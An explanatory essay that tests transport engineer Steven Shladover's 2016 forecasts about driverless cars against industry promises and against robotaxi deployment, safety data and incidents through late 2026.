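# Steven Shladover's caution about driverless cars as a test case for AI forecasting

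## What did Shladover forecast, and what was the industry promising?

Steven Shladover is a transport engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked on automated driving since 1973. In 2016, while carmakers and technology companies were promising driverless cars by about 2020, he wrote that a car able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075. He also expected that cars would drive themselves under restricted conditions within about ten years.

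Predictions about artificial intelligence are often too vague to check, but those about driving are a partial exception. An expert with decades in the field published dates for driverless cars that were very different from those of companies with money at stake, and ten years have since passed. The episode is therefore a reasonable test of how far to trust either kind of forecaster about when a machine will be able to do something. But the comparison only works if the forecasts and the promises were about the same thing, and often they were not.

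### The forecaster and his preferred approach

According to the Transportation Research Board, Shladover's research began with his master's and doctoral theses at MIT, and he joined the California PATH program at Berkeley in 1989. California's transport department and the University of California had founded PATH in 1986 (Fishelson and Moura, 2025). Shladover led its research on automated highways and retired as a program manager in November 2017.

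In August 1997, a national consortium demonstrated several kinds of automated driving in San Diego, including PATH's. Eight Buick LeSabres travelled in a line along Interstate 15 at highway speed, 6.5 metres apart, with computers steering, accelerating and braking. Each car stayed in its lane by sensing magnets buried in the road every four feet, and kept its distance using radar and a radio link that supplied the speed and acceleration of other cars in the line 50 times a second. The aim was to fit more traffic onto existing roads. California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* put the capacity of a lane run this way at about 4,300 vehicles an hour, compared with roughly 2,000 with human drivers.

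Shladover does not oppose automation. Scientific American's *The Road to Self-Driving Cars* (2016) quotes him calling it "a tool for solving transportation problems". He wants vehicles to communicate with each other and with the road. In a May 2015 slide deck, *Road Vehicle Automation History, Opportunities and Challenges*, he called cars without such links "deaf-mute" and argued that automation would relieve congestion and save energy only if the vehicles cooperated.

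The companies whose promises Shladover doubted were mostly building cars that rely on their own sensors and maps. That idea also has a long history. *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration* describes a rival "free agent" demonstration that Carnegie Mellon University led at the San Diego event. Jim Rillings, the consortium's program manager, told Government Technology afterwards that vision-based systems were less reliable than magnetic markers, at least at that stage.

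Shladover spent his career on automated highways, which gave him a motive to underrate self-contained driverless cars, and he was certainly more hopeful about his own approach. In *What If Cars Could Drive Themselves?*, Shladover (2000) called automated vehicles on segregated lanes "a realistic goal for the next decade". Sixteen years later he still wrote that such lanes would "soon" allow buses and trucks to run at higher levels of automation. But the 2000 article had already listed software safety and fault detection as unsolved problems for the automated highway itself. He later raised the same problems against the self-contained car, so he did not invent them to use against a rival approach, though bias may have affected how much weight he gave them.

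### The levels of automation

To understand Shladover's forecasts, readers need to know the scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering body. The scale runs from Level 0, where a human does everything, to Level 5. The examples below come from Shladover's 2015 slides.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road | Adaptive cruise control |
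| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at once | Traffic jam assist |
| 3 | Drives in certain situations | May read or text, but must take over within seconds when alerted | Traffic jam pilot |
| 4 | Drives with no human backup, under stated conditions | May sleep while those conditions hold | Freeway pilot, campus shuttle, driverless valet parking |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Nothing | Automated taxi, "even for children" |

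Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain. It covers the places, road types, speeds, weather and light for which they designed the system. A slow shuttle in a retirement community and a taxi that covers an entire city but stops for snow are both Level 4. Level 4 can therefore spread very widely without becoming Level 5, and a date for "driverless cars" means little unless the forecaster specifies the level and the domain.

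The level numbers could be misleading. Strether (2016) pointed out in *Self-Driving Cars* that "Level 4" on its own was ambiguous, because the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, still had a separate scale that ended at 4 in 2016. Strether also quoted the technologist Brad Templeton, who objected that numbered levels lead people to expect progress from each level to the next. Some companies did not plan to follow that sequence. Ford, for example, planned to skip Level 3.

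### The forecasts

Shladover's best-known forecast is in his June 2016 Scientific American article *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*. He wrote that he used to tell people Level 5 would not become feasible "until after 2040", but people then began quoting him as saying it would arrive in 2040. His new answer was 2075, for vehicles that could drive "in every situation". He said they might come earlier, but "not by much".

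The 2015 slides support his complaint about the misquotation. They include a chart of "Personal Estimates of Market Introductions", which plots the five levels of automation against five settings, from a fully segregated guideway to "everywhere". Colours show the dates, and the last one in the key is ">>2040", meaning much later than 2040. Elsewhere in the slides, he gave the date for Level 5 as "Many decades".

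Shladover's reasoning doesn't support a date as exact as 2075. He attached no probability to it and didn't derive it from a model. His article gives technical reasons for expecting a long wait, chiefly the difficulty of proving that the software is safe, but those reasons don't favor 2075 over 2060 or 2100. A reader also can't tell whether he gave Level 5 by 2050 one chance in five or one in a hundred. Since the date comes straight after the complaint about 2040, he may have chosen it partly to stop people from mistaking an earliest date for a prediction. That is a guess, but it fits the looser way he spoke elsewhere. In a radio interview that same June, KERA's *Self-Driving Cars* (2016), he put full automation "many, many decades in the future". Strether quotes him telling both adult audiences and students not to expect it in their lifetimes. A student aged 20 in 2016 would turn 79 in 2075,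 so the statements roughly agree.

He was more specific about Level 4, which he expected "probably within the coming decade". He described four forms of it:

- valet parking in garages closed to pedestrians and ordinary cars;
- low-speed shuttles in pedestrian zones, business parks and campuses;
- buses and trucks on lanes segregated from other traffic;
- private cars that drive themselves on designated stretches of freeway, probably only in fair weather and where the road has been mapped in detail.

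He thought the freeway systems would be the most widespread. The slides from a year earlier gave the date for Level 4 in ordinary cars as "Starting 2020 – 2025?" and described the special uses as perhaps "just a few years away".

The list doesn't include a driverless taxi in ordinary city traffic. Shladover had considered city driving, since the 2015 chart has a row for "some urban streets", but he put the automated taxi under Level 5 because he had in mind one that could pick up a passenger anywhere and go to any destination. The companies were planning taxis confined to certain areas, which count as Level 4, so he and the companies were partly talking about different vehicles.

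Shladover was doubtful about Level 3. A driver who has stopped watching the road may not refocus in time to handle an emergency, and some carmakers had told him they would not attempt Level 3 for that reason. He wrote that outside slow traffic jams it was "conceivable that level-three automation will never happen".

Shladover was still cautious in January 2019, after the busiest years of industry promises. Announcing a talk he gave that month, the MIT Club of Northern California said that problems of perception and safety assurance (showing that a system is safe enough) led to "conservative estimates" for when highly automated vehicles would appear. It also said the difficulties varied with the level of automation and the operational design domain.

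### What the companies promised

Shladover's example of the industry's promises was Carlos Ghosn, then head of Nissan, whom he described as confidently proclaiming that automated cars would be on the road by 2020. Shladover's paraphrase doesn't specify the level of automation or the conditions in which the cars would operate. He suggested that many people presumably took the claim to mean Level 5, and added that "no one expects" Level 5 to be on the market by then.

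Ford was much more specific. In a release of 16 August 2016, which Electrek reprinted in *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021*, it announced its intent to have a "fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021". The car would have no steering wheel or pedals and would be available in high volumes for use in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that sales to consumers would come later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* reported that BMW and Volvo were also planning driverless cars by 2021.

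John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, made a bolder prediction about scale. Strether quotes his 2016 prediction that autonomous fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years", and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Strether read this as a promise of Level 5, but it need not be one, since Level 4 cars working only in Lyft's busiest areas could in principle carry most of its passengers.

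On 31 May 2018, Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, and Fiat Chrysler announced an agreement to add "up to 62,000" Chrysler Pacifica minivans to Waymo's fleet, with deliveries to begin in late 2018 (Stellantis, *FCA US LLC Expands Partnership With Waymo*, 2018). Waymo had already received 600 of the minivans when the plan was announced. The 62,000 figure was a maximum, and Waymo gave no date for completing the order, as Fortune (2018) noted. The companies did give dates for the start of deliveries and for the launch, later that year, of a service that the public could summon with an app. The plan was for Level 4 automation, and *Levels of Automation* (2023), published by San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, lists Waymo among the companies striving for that level.

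Elon Musk of Tesla came closest to promising Level 5. In remarks that Strether quotes, Musk called autonomous driving almost "a solved problem", a few years off, and said an owner would be able to tell the car to "go here, go there, or anything", with no limit on where it could drive. By September 2017 he was saying that people were two years from "sleeping in our cars", according to Fortune (2017), which a Level 4 system that worked only on freeways would satisfy. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the following year with self-driving hardware so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". The roboticist Rodney Brooks reproduced the remark a month later from an article in The Ringer, whose author described it as Level 5. That label is the journalist's, because the words Brooks reproduced do not say where the cars would be able to do this.

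Once the levels of automation are specified, the disagreement looks smaller than the gap between 2021 and 2075 suggests. Ford's 2021 date for a Level 4 car falls within Shladover's own tentative window of 2020 to 2025. He and Ford also agreed about Level 3, which Ford's technology chief, Raj Nair, wanted to avoid because of the handover between system and driver. They differed over where Level 4 would come first (Shladover expected freeways and closed sites, and Ford expected taxi service) and how fast it would grow. Shladover's forecast directly conflicted with Musk's promise that a car would be able to go anywhere within a few years.

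### Where the gap came from

Shladover's first explanation for rising expectations was loose language. His slides list "driverless", "self-driving" and "autonomous" as terms that range from misleading to wrong, and he complained in Scientific American that the popular media applied them indiscriminately to very different technologies. He wrote that marketers composed publicity "to support a wide range of interpretations" of how much driving their products automated. Journalists had an incentive to pick the most optimistic interpretation because it was more exciting, and the publicity and news coverage reinforced each other.

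Documents from the time support him fairly well. SAE calls Level 5 "full automation" and Level 4 "high automation", but Ford's press release called its Level 4 car "fully autonomous", and headlines repeated the phrase. A reader who knew SAE's scale could work out the car's limits, but most readers didn't know it. Even the journalist who reported Shladover's own doubts, in the passage Strether quotes, explained Level 5 as cars "that require no human input", which is just as true of Level 4.

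Promises also became firmer as other people repeated them. In December 2016 the roboticist Henrik Christensen told a newspaper that "all the automotive companies", naming Daimler, GM and Ford, were saying they would have driverless cars on the road within five years. The World Economic Forum's *The car industry is heading towards a driverless future* (2017) repeated this, along with his prediction that children born that year would never drive. Yet GM's president, Dan Ammann, had declined to give an interviewer a date, and Strether had quoted his refusal two months before Christensen spoke.

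The companies also feared missing out. Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, said he did not know when self-driving cars would make up a significant part of its fleet, but he could not risk being wrong: "I have to be tied for first at the least." An executive in that position has reason to spend heavily and sound confident whatever the engineers privately expect, so such announcements are better evidence of competition between firms than of when the cars would be ready.

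## Why did he expect full automation to take decades?

Shladover expected full automation to take decades because he thought both the driving itself and proving that it was safe would be hard. A car that goes everywhere will meet a huge number of situations that are each rare but together common, which engineers call the long tail. Even if a carmaker built a car that could handle almost all of them, it might have no way to show a regulator that it could.

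He seems to have worried more about the software than about unusual situations on the road. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Face Serious Roadblocks, Experts Say* covers a 2014 panel in Detroit where he called glare from fallen snow and the erratic behaviour of small children "potentially manageable". He counted design errors, specification errors and coding bugs among the "much harder" problems.

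### The human baseline

Both arguments start from how rarely human drivers crash. In *Practical Challenges to Deploying Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shladover (2018) put the US averages at 3.4 million vehicle hours between fatal crashes and 61,400 between injury crashes, or 390 years and 7 years of non-stop driving. The figures in his 2016 article, 3.3 million and 64,000, are close enough that the difference doesn't affect either argument.

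Matching these figures is arguably too low a target, because they average over all drivers, including drunk ones. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, noted that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Sweden's intervals between crashes are about twice as long as America's. In his 2015 slides, Shladover said automated cars would have to be "significantly" safer than today's driving, but left open whether that meant two, five or ten times.

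### How many objects may a car miss?

Shladover used the baseline of one fatal crash per 3.4 million hours of driving to estimate how reliably a car must recognise objects. If a car on a moderately busy highway has to recognise one object every second, it will have to recognise about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ objects in that time. If a single miss causes a fatal crash, the car can miss only one of them, so it needs a success rate of roughly 99.99999999%. For dense city traffic, he assumed ten objects a second, which cuts the allowable error rate to a tenth. He said engineers at the time considered a 90% success rate very good in a fairly complex environment.

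The arithmetic is correct, but the target can't be right, because the same calculation implies that human drivers overlook only one object in 12 billion. People overlook things every day, nearly always without consequences.

One reason they do is that most misses are harmless, whereas the calculation counts every miss as fatal. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) says that detection software's errors "are not equally consequential". Its example of a dangerous error is predicting that a truck is farther away than it is.

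The calculation also assumes that the car looks at each object only once. A camera takes 20 to 30 pictures a second, and an object usually stays in view for several seconds. If errors were independent from one picture to the next, a detector that catches 90% of objects would miss the same object ten times in a row only once in 10¹⁰ tries, which would meet Shladover's target.

But the looks aren't independent. Consecutive pictures are nearly identical, and whatever made the system miss an object in one, such as low sun or an odd shape, is often still there in the next. Separate detectors can miss the same objects too. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained neural networks on the same image-recognition tasks while varying their data, design and starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the errors had a correlation of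 about 0.6. At that correlation, two networks that each miss 10% of objects would both miss the same 6.4%, since 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only 1%. The experiments used small academic image sets, so the 0.6 may not carry over to cars, but errors in cars' detectors are probably correlated too.

Different kinds of sensor help more, because darkness blinds a camera but not a radar. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes a hypothetical camera system and a separate radar-and-lidar system (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), each of which fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 100 million hours. But according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), designers can reduce, but not entirely remove, the causes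 of failure that different sensors share. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (November 2026), Possenti, Cianca and colleagues still knew of no earlier systematic catalogue of how simultaneous faults of different kinds interact.

In the same slides, Shladover called for combining radar, lidar, video, detailed maps and wireless links, so his calculation leaves out protection that he thought necessary. He had ruled out the heavy redundancy used in airliners in Scientific American because a consumer's car must be affordable. That objection is weaker for a taxi that earns money all day, and he later made much the same point about commercial fleets.

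The ten nines are therefore not a usable specification. The calculation still correctly shows that a score of 90% or 99% on ordinary objects is a poor guide to the risk of fatal crashes. Fatal crashes depend on misses that persist over repeated looks and across different sensors, and these are most likely with unusual objects and conditions.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

Shladover pointed out that a driverless car must detect dangerous but inconspicuous objects, such as a brick in the path of a tyre, while ignoring alarming but harmless ones, such as a paper bag or a metallised balloon. A more sensitive detector catches more bricks but also makes the car brake for more bags. If a car assessed 3,600 objects an hour, even one false alarm in 10,000 would make it brake needlessly about every three hours.

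He thought a safe system could miss virtually no hazards and a useful one could raise very few false alarms. These requirements conflict less at low speed, because the sensors have more time and a needless stop hurts nobody. His rule of "When in doubt, stop" is therefore safer for a campus shuttle than for a car on a freeway, which is a large part of why he expected campus shuttles decades before a car that could go anywhere.

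### Climbing Everest

Shladover compared reaching full automation to climbing Mount Everest. A system that handles 90% of the scenarios it meets is like a climber who has flown from San Francisco to New Delhi and covered 90% of the distance. At 99% the climber has reached Kathmandu, and at 99.99% has hiked to base camp. His slide then reads, "And now comes the really hard work!" The summit is 99.99999999%, which is comparable to an average skilled driver.

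The figure is the same as in the perception calculation, but here it applies to scenarios instead of objects, and he didn't explain why the two should match. The comparison is more useful for its idea that each additional nine of reliability takes more work than the last. There is good reason to expect this, because a system that fails every few minutes gives its engineers plenty of failures to study, while one that fails once in a million miles gives them hardly any. But the effect depends on how much the cars drive. A fleet a hundred times larger finds rare failures a hundred times faster, an advantage with no equivalent in climbing Everest.

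He also had data on how far driverless cars were from matching human drivers. Shladover estimated from the company's 2017 report to California's regulator, which he called ambiguous, that Waymo's cars drove about 5,600 miles between critical events, 9% farther than in 2016. He put human drivers at perhaps 300,000 miles between crashes of any kind. At 9% a year, closing that gap would take 46 years. He didn't make this projection, and he gave his 2075 date before these figures came out, but it shows how someone looking at the evidence of the time could expect full automation to take decades. The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. If the distance between events had doubled every year, closing the gap would have taken six years.

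His argument assumed that the car has no driver to fall back on. About five years after the 2016 article, he wrote in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* that virtually every developer of such vehicles expected to use remote assistance, in which staff at an operations centre advise a car that can't determine what to do. They might interpret a police officer's gestures or find a way around an obstacle. This considerably reduces the number of rare situations the car must resolve by itself, provided it can recognise that it is stuck and wait safely. Remote assistance doesn't help with hazards that the car fails to detect or that leave only a fraction of a second to react.

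### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Shladover thought the obvious way to prove that a car is safe, driving it and counting the crashes, was impractical because testers would need "hundreds of millions, if not billions, of miles". He didn't show how he reached that figure.

If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. After n miles without a death, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made that record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and lowering the bound to that rate would take 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death.

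Kalra and Paddock also arrived at 275 million miles, and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, since it would have only about a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. After a single death, the required distance rises to roughly 435 million miles.

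Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far longer. The table gives the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate no higher than that of human drivers, if the car has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
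| Failure rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row assumes that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For deaths, 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance. The distances are so large because the two death counts being compared are similar. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better car about 99. Testing a car only 5% safer would take 215 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised such estimates, including those from Mobileye and Volvo, for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure doesn't depend on that approximation.

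Shladover's range was about right for deaths but too pessimistic for injuries, for which a large fleet could gather the evidence in a reasonable time. Also, Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before it released the cars to the public, but a company that starts with a small service can collect miles as it grows. CleanTechnica has since reported 270 million driverless miles for Waymo.

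Those miles don't settle the matter by themselves, because the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Lorenzo Strigini, in a post to a safety-engineering mailing list quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended the RAND conclusion on that assumption, and only where miles without accidents are the sole evidence. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that changing one line of the planning software would restart the count. They worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, and were promoting another method, but the difficulty is real because companies change their software often.

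The mileage argument is also hard to reconcile with Shladover's own forecast. He expected private cars to drive themselves on freeways within about ten years, yet proving safety takes longer there because deaths are rarer. Gottschalk and colleagues give 1.1 deaths per billion kilometres on German motorways in 2019, against 4.0 on all German roads, which would make the test between three and four times as long. If cars could go on sale only after such a proof, his freeway systems would have had to wait as well. He must have expected the authorities to accept weaker evidence for restricted systems, and if they would accept it for freeways, they might also accept it for taxis in a few cities.

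Shladover told GoAuto (2017) that there was no technical standard a vehicle could be shown to meet before going on the road, and that writing one would be "incredibly complicated".

### Proof by mathematics, and the comparison with aircraft

A mathematical proof that the software is safe would remove the need for all those miles, but in 2016 Shladover wrote that such formal methods worked only for very simple applications. The Mobileye proposal, an attempt to go further, defines a safe distance and a proper response to danger, and shows that no accidents would happen if every road user followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to verify that cars obeying these rules don't collide, but only for movement along the lane.

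These proofs cover how a car drives once it has located everything around it. They assume, for example, that the vehicle ahead won't brake harder than a stated limit. They don't establish that the car has detected that vehicle. Proving that would require an exact definition of what every vehicle and pedestrian can look like to a camera, which more powerful provers wouldn't supply. Shladover's doubts about formal proof are therefore stronger for perception than for planning.

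Shladover used aircraft to suggest how much work full automation would take. By his figures, software verification and validation accounts for half the cost of developing a new aircraft, even though aircraft software is much simpler than a driverless car's. An autopilot rarely deals with more than one or two nearby aircraft and has tens of seconds to decide, while a driverless car must track dozens of objects and react within fractions of a second.

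In his slides, he then tried to quantify how much harder it is to automate a car than an airliner. He scored each factor in orders of magnitude: 1 for the objects each vehicle must track, 4 for the vehicles in the region, 3 for the accuracy of distance measurements, 1 for the accuracy of speed measurements, 2 for reaction time and 3 for affordable cost. He subtracted 4 because carmakers produce so many more units, and concluded that automating cars is ten orders of magnitude harder.

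This total means very little. Adding orders of magnitude multiplies the factors, but a measurement that must be a thousand times finer isn't necessarily a thousand times harder to make. He wanted distances accurate to about 10 centimetres, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes lidar as precise to the millimetre. The largest factor is for monitoring about a million vehicles in a region, which resembles air traffic control and has little to do with a self-contained car. The point about verification costs is much stronger and doesn't depend on the total.

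### Would identical cars learn to drive differently?

In 2016, some people suggested that machine learning would solve the problem, with cars studying millions of hours of driving and continuing to learn on the road. Shladover objected that machine learning is "nondeterministic". He wrote that two identical cars that left the factory together would "behave very differently" after a year in different traffic. A regulator who had tested one would therefore know little about the other.

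Robotaxi companies can train their driving software centrally, which avoids the serious problem that would arise if each car learned on its own. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which software called the Critic searches the fleet's driving records for poor behaviour. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them, and tests the result in simulation. It releases the new version to the cars only after a safety review. The cars run smaller models trained to imitate large ones that stay off the vehicles. Lessons from one car's mistakes go into a release shared by the whole fleet, so this learning doesn't make the cars behave differently from one another.

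Shladover was answering a proposal people had actually made, but he treated one way of using machine learning as the only way. His 2015 slides contain a better version of the objection. In them he explained "non-deterministic" as "unpredictable", and a model can be unpredictable without changing. Even if it always gives the same output for the same input, nobody can list what it will do with inputs it has never received.

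Waymo accepts much of this. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Each car therefore runs a separate system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Rivals such as Tesla and Wayve rely more heavily on a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Thirumalai said such networks could not meet Waymo's safety bar on their own, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

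Central training also carries a risk, because any flaw in a release reaches every car that receives it. Each release is also a new system in the sense that worried Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Waymo relies on simulation to test the changes, but says that no amount of simulation can replicate what its cars meet when they drive alone. Its standard for release is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a judgement about evidence that is much less than the proof Shladover had in mind. In his later article, he wrote that safety assurance was still the "dominant technological challenge", and that society would first have to decide how safe is safe enough.

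## How have the forecasts held up by late 2026?

Shladover was right that Level 4 would arrive within a decade, but he expected a different kind of Level 4 from the one that spread. Most of the companies' promises failed, and the companies were further off on the number of cars than on dates. Shladover's Level 5 forecast has almost 50 years left to run, so the fact that it hasn't failed yet is little evidence that it's right.

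### The companies' promises

| Who | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosn, Nissan | Automated cars on the road by 2020 | Too vague to grade strictly, but Nissan had no driverless car on sale |
| Ford | Level 4 taxis in high volume in 2021 | Failed. Argo AI, the developer Ford was backing, closed in 2022 |
| BMW and Volvo | Driverless cars by 2021 | Failed |
| Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides autonomous within five years, and private car ownership nearly over in big US cities by 2025 | Both failed |
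| Waymo | A public ride service in 2018 | Began that December for selected riders, with staff at the wheel. Driverless rides for everyone followed in 2020, in one area |
| Waymo and Fiat Chrysler | Up to 62,000 minivans, with no completion date | Waymo's whole fleet in November 2026 was 4,488 vehicles |
| Musk, Tesla | Sleeping in the car by about 2019, and a million cars in 2020 that needed no attention | Both failed |

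In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Anyone who had promised only that some driverless cars would carry passengers by 2020 would have been right. The companies were wrong because they promised high volumes or a car that could go anywhere.

Musk's promise is the clearest failure because it gave both a number and a year. Three years after his deadline, Scientific American's *‘Robo-Taxi Takeover’ Hits Speed Bumps* (2023) still described Teslas as needing a human driver's oversight at all times. Christensen's prediction that children born in 2017 would never drive can't be judged yet, because those children are nine.

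### Level 4 within a decade

Shladover's decade ended in June 2026. By then Waymo had carried paying passengers without a driver for more than five years, so he was right about the timing. The Phoenix service also opened at the start of the 2020 to 2025 window in his 2015 slides.

Waymo now operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In California alone, it completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Axios reported that Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by August, and *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) put the autonomous total above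 300 million by late October.

The business is less settled than the technology. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California that quarter had no rider aboard. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo had an operating loss of $2.05 billion, according to Fraga.

Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, and began giving some rides there without one in January 2026. Chinese companies are much further along than Tesla. Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, similar to Waymo's total. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Baidu's smaller rival WeRide is expanding in Europe, most recently into Denmark through a partnership with the car-sharing firm GreenMobility.

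Shladover was less accurate about the form Level 4 would take. None of his four examples became the main one:

- Driverless valet parking exists, but on a tiny scale. Bosch and Mercedes won approval for it in a garage at Stuttgart airport in 2022.
- Low-speed shuttles ran in many trials, usually with an attendant aboard.
- Driverless trucks appeared on ordinary Texas freeways instead of segregated lanes. Aurora began freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, then put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.
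- Private cars that drive themselves on freeways, which he thought would be the most widespread, have not become a common product.

Driverless taxis came to mixed city traffic before freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, five years after its driverless taxis started on ordinary streets.

Shladover's own rule of "When in doubt, stop" could have led him to the right order, city streets before freeways, since stopping is much safer in town. He seems to have given more weight to the complexity of city streets than to how little harm most mistakes do at 25 miles an hour. He also had private buyers in mind, who could not afford a driverless taxi's sensors.

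Shladover's doubts about Level 3 have held up only in part. In 2022 Mercedes began selling a Level 3 system in Germany for motorway traffic below 60 km/h, which fits his exception for slow traffic jams. In December 2024 German regulators approved a version that works at up to 95 km/h, so Level 3 is no longer limited to traffic jams, though few drivers have it.

### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

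The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes involving the company's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025 with crashes involving human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. They gave more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drove most, and adjusted for injury crashes that people never report to the police.

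| Crash type | Waymo's rate against the human rate |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% lower |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% lower |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 82% lower |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death | 85% lower |

The figure for serious injuries is the least certain because such crashes are rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%, but even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement. Waymo has since claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

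The study covers too few miles to settle the question of deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a total of zero or one would be almost no evidence either way. Even over 300 million miles, the expected number is only about three. The 275-million-mile test also requires a record with no deaths, and it is not obvious which deaths to count. For example, in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died.

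The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo reported 201 collisions to the California regulator for the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. One collision every 166,000 miles looks worse than the 300,000 miles between crashes that Shladover estimated for human drivers. But the regulator counts any contact, however minor, as Hubbard points out, and people rarely report a scraped bumper.

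Shladover told Scientific American in 2023 that there was "not yet enough data available to the public" to judge whether robotaxis were safer than human drivers. The companies didn't share everything they collected, and the data on human drivers covered only major collisions. A fair comparison would also have to account for how far the cars drove and under what conditions.

That position was reasonable when the companies had only hundreds of driverless taxis. It is harder to defend now for injury crashes on city streets, because Kusano and colleagues had data from far more miles and compared the cars with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo employees did the study, which is a reason for others to repeat it, but the choice of benchmark can't easily explain reductions of 80% or more. The study left out freeways, where Waymo had its worst problems in 2026.

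The result also counts against the most pessimistic reading of the early data, which was that Waymo would need 46 years to match human drivers if it kept improving at its early rate. Waymo matched them on injury crashes within its service areas in fewer than eight years.

### Collecting the evidence after the launch

Shladover's argument about proof was largely correct, but the difficulty of proof delayed Level 4 less than it might have, because no authority required statistical proof before the cars carried passengers. Waymo started in a small area and collected most of its miles while already running a service.

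Waymo still adds each city in steps, risking a limited number of trips at each stage to learn whether it can expand. Paoletto describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. In Dallas, Waymo began taking riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) described driverless testing on the city's freeways as the last step before passengers could use those routes.

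This approach exposes the public to cars whose safety nobody has yet proved, and it depends on companies reporting their failures honestly. Both problems arose at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. Within ten days, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet there. That October another Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom a different car had already struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits and said Cruise had at first failed to disclose the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

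Cruise had also said that its cars were safer than human drivers. Its collapse supports Shladover's complaint about public data, which he made a month before the accident.

### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo's freeway service has had two long interruptions in its first year. The company suspended it in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began to restore it in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*). According to Rivers, Waymo then recorded another eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

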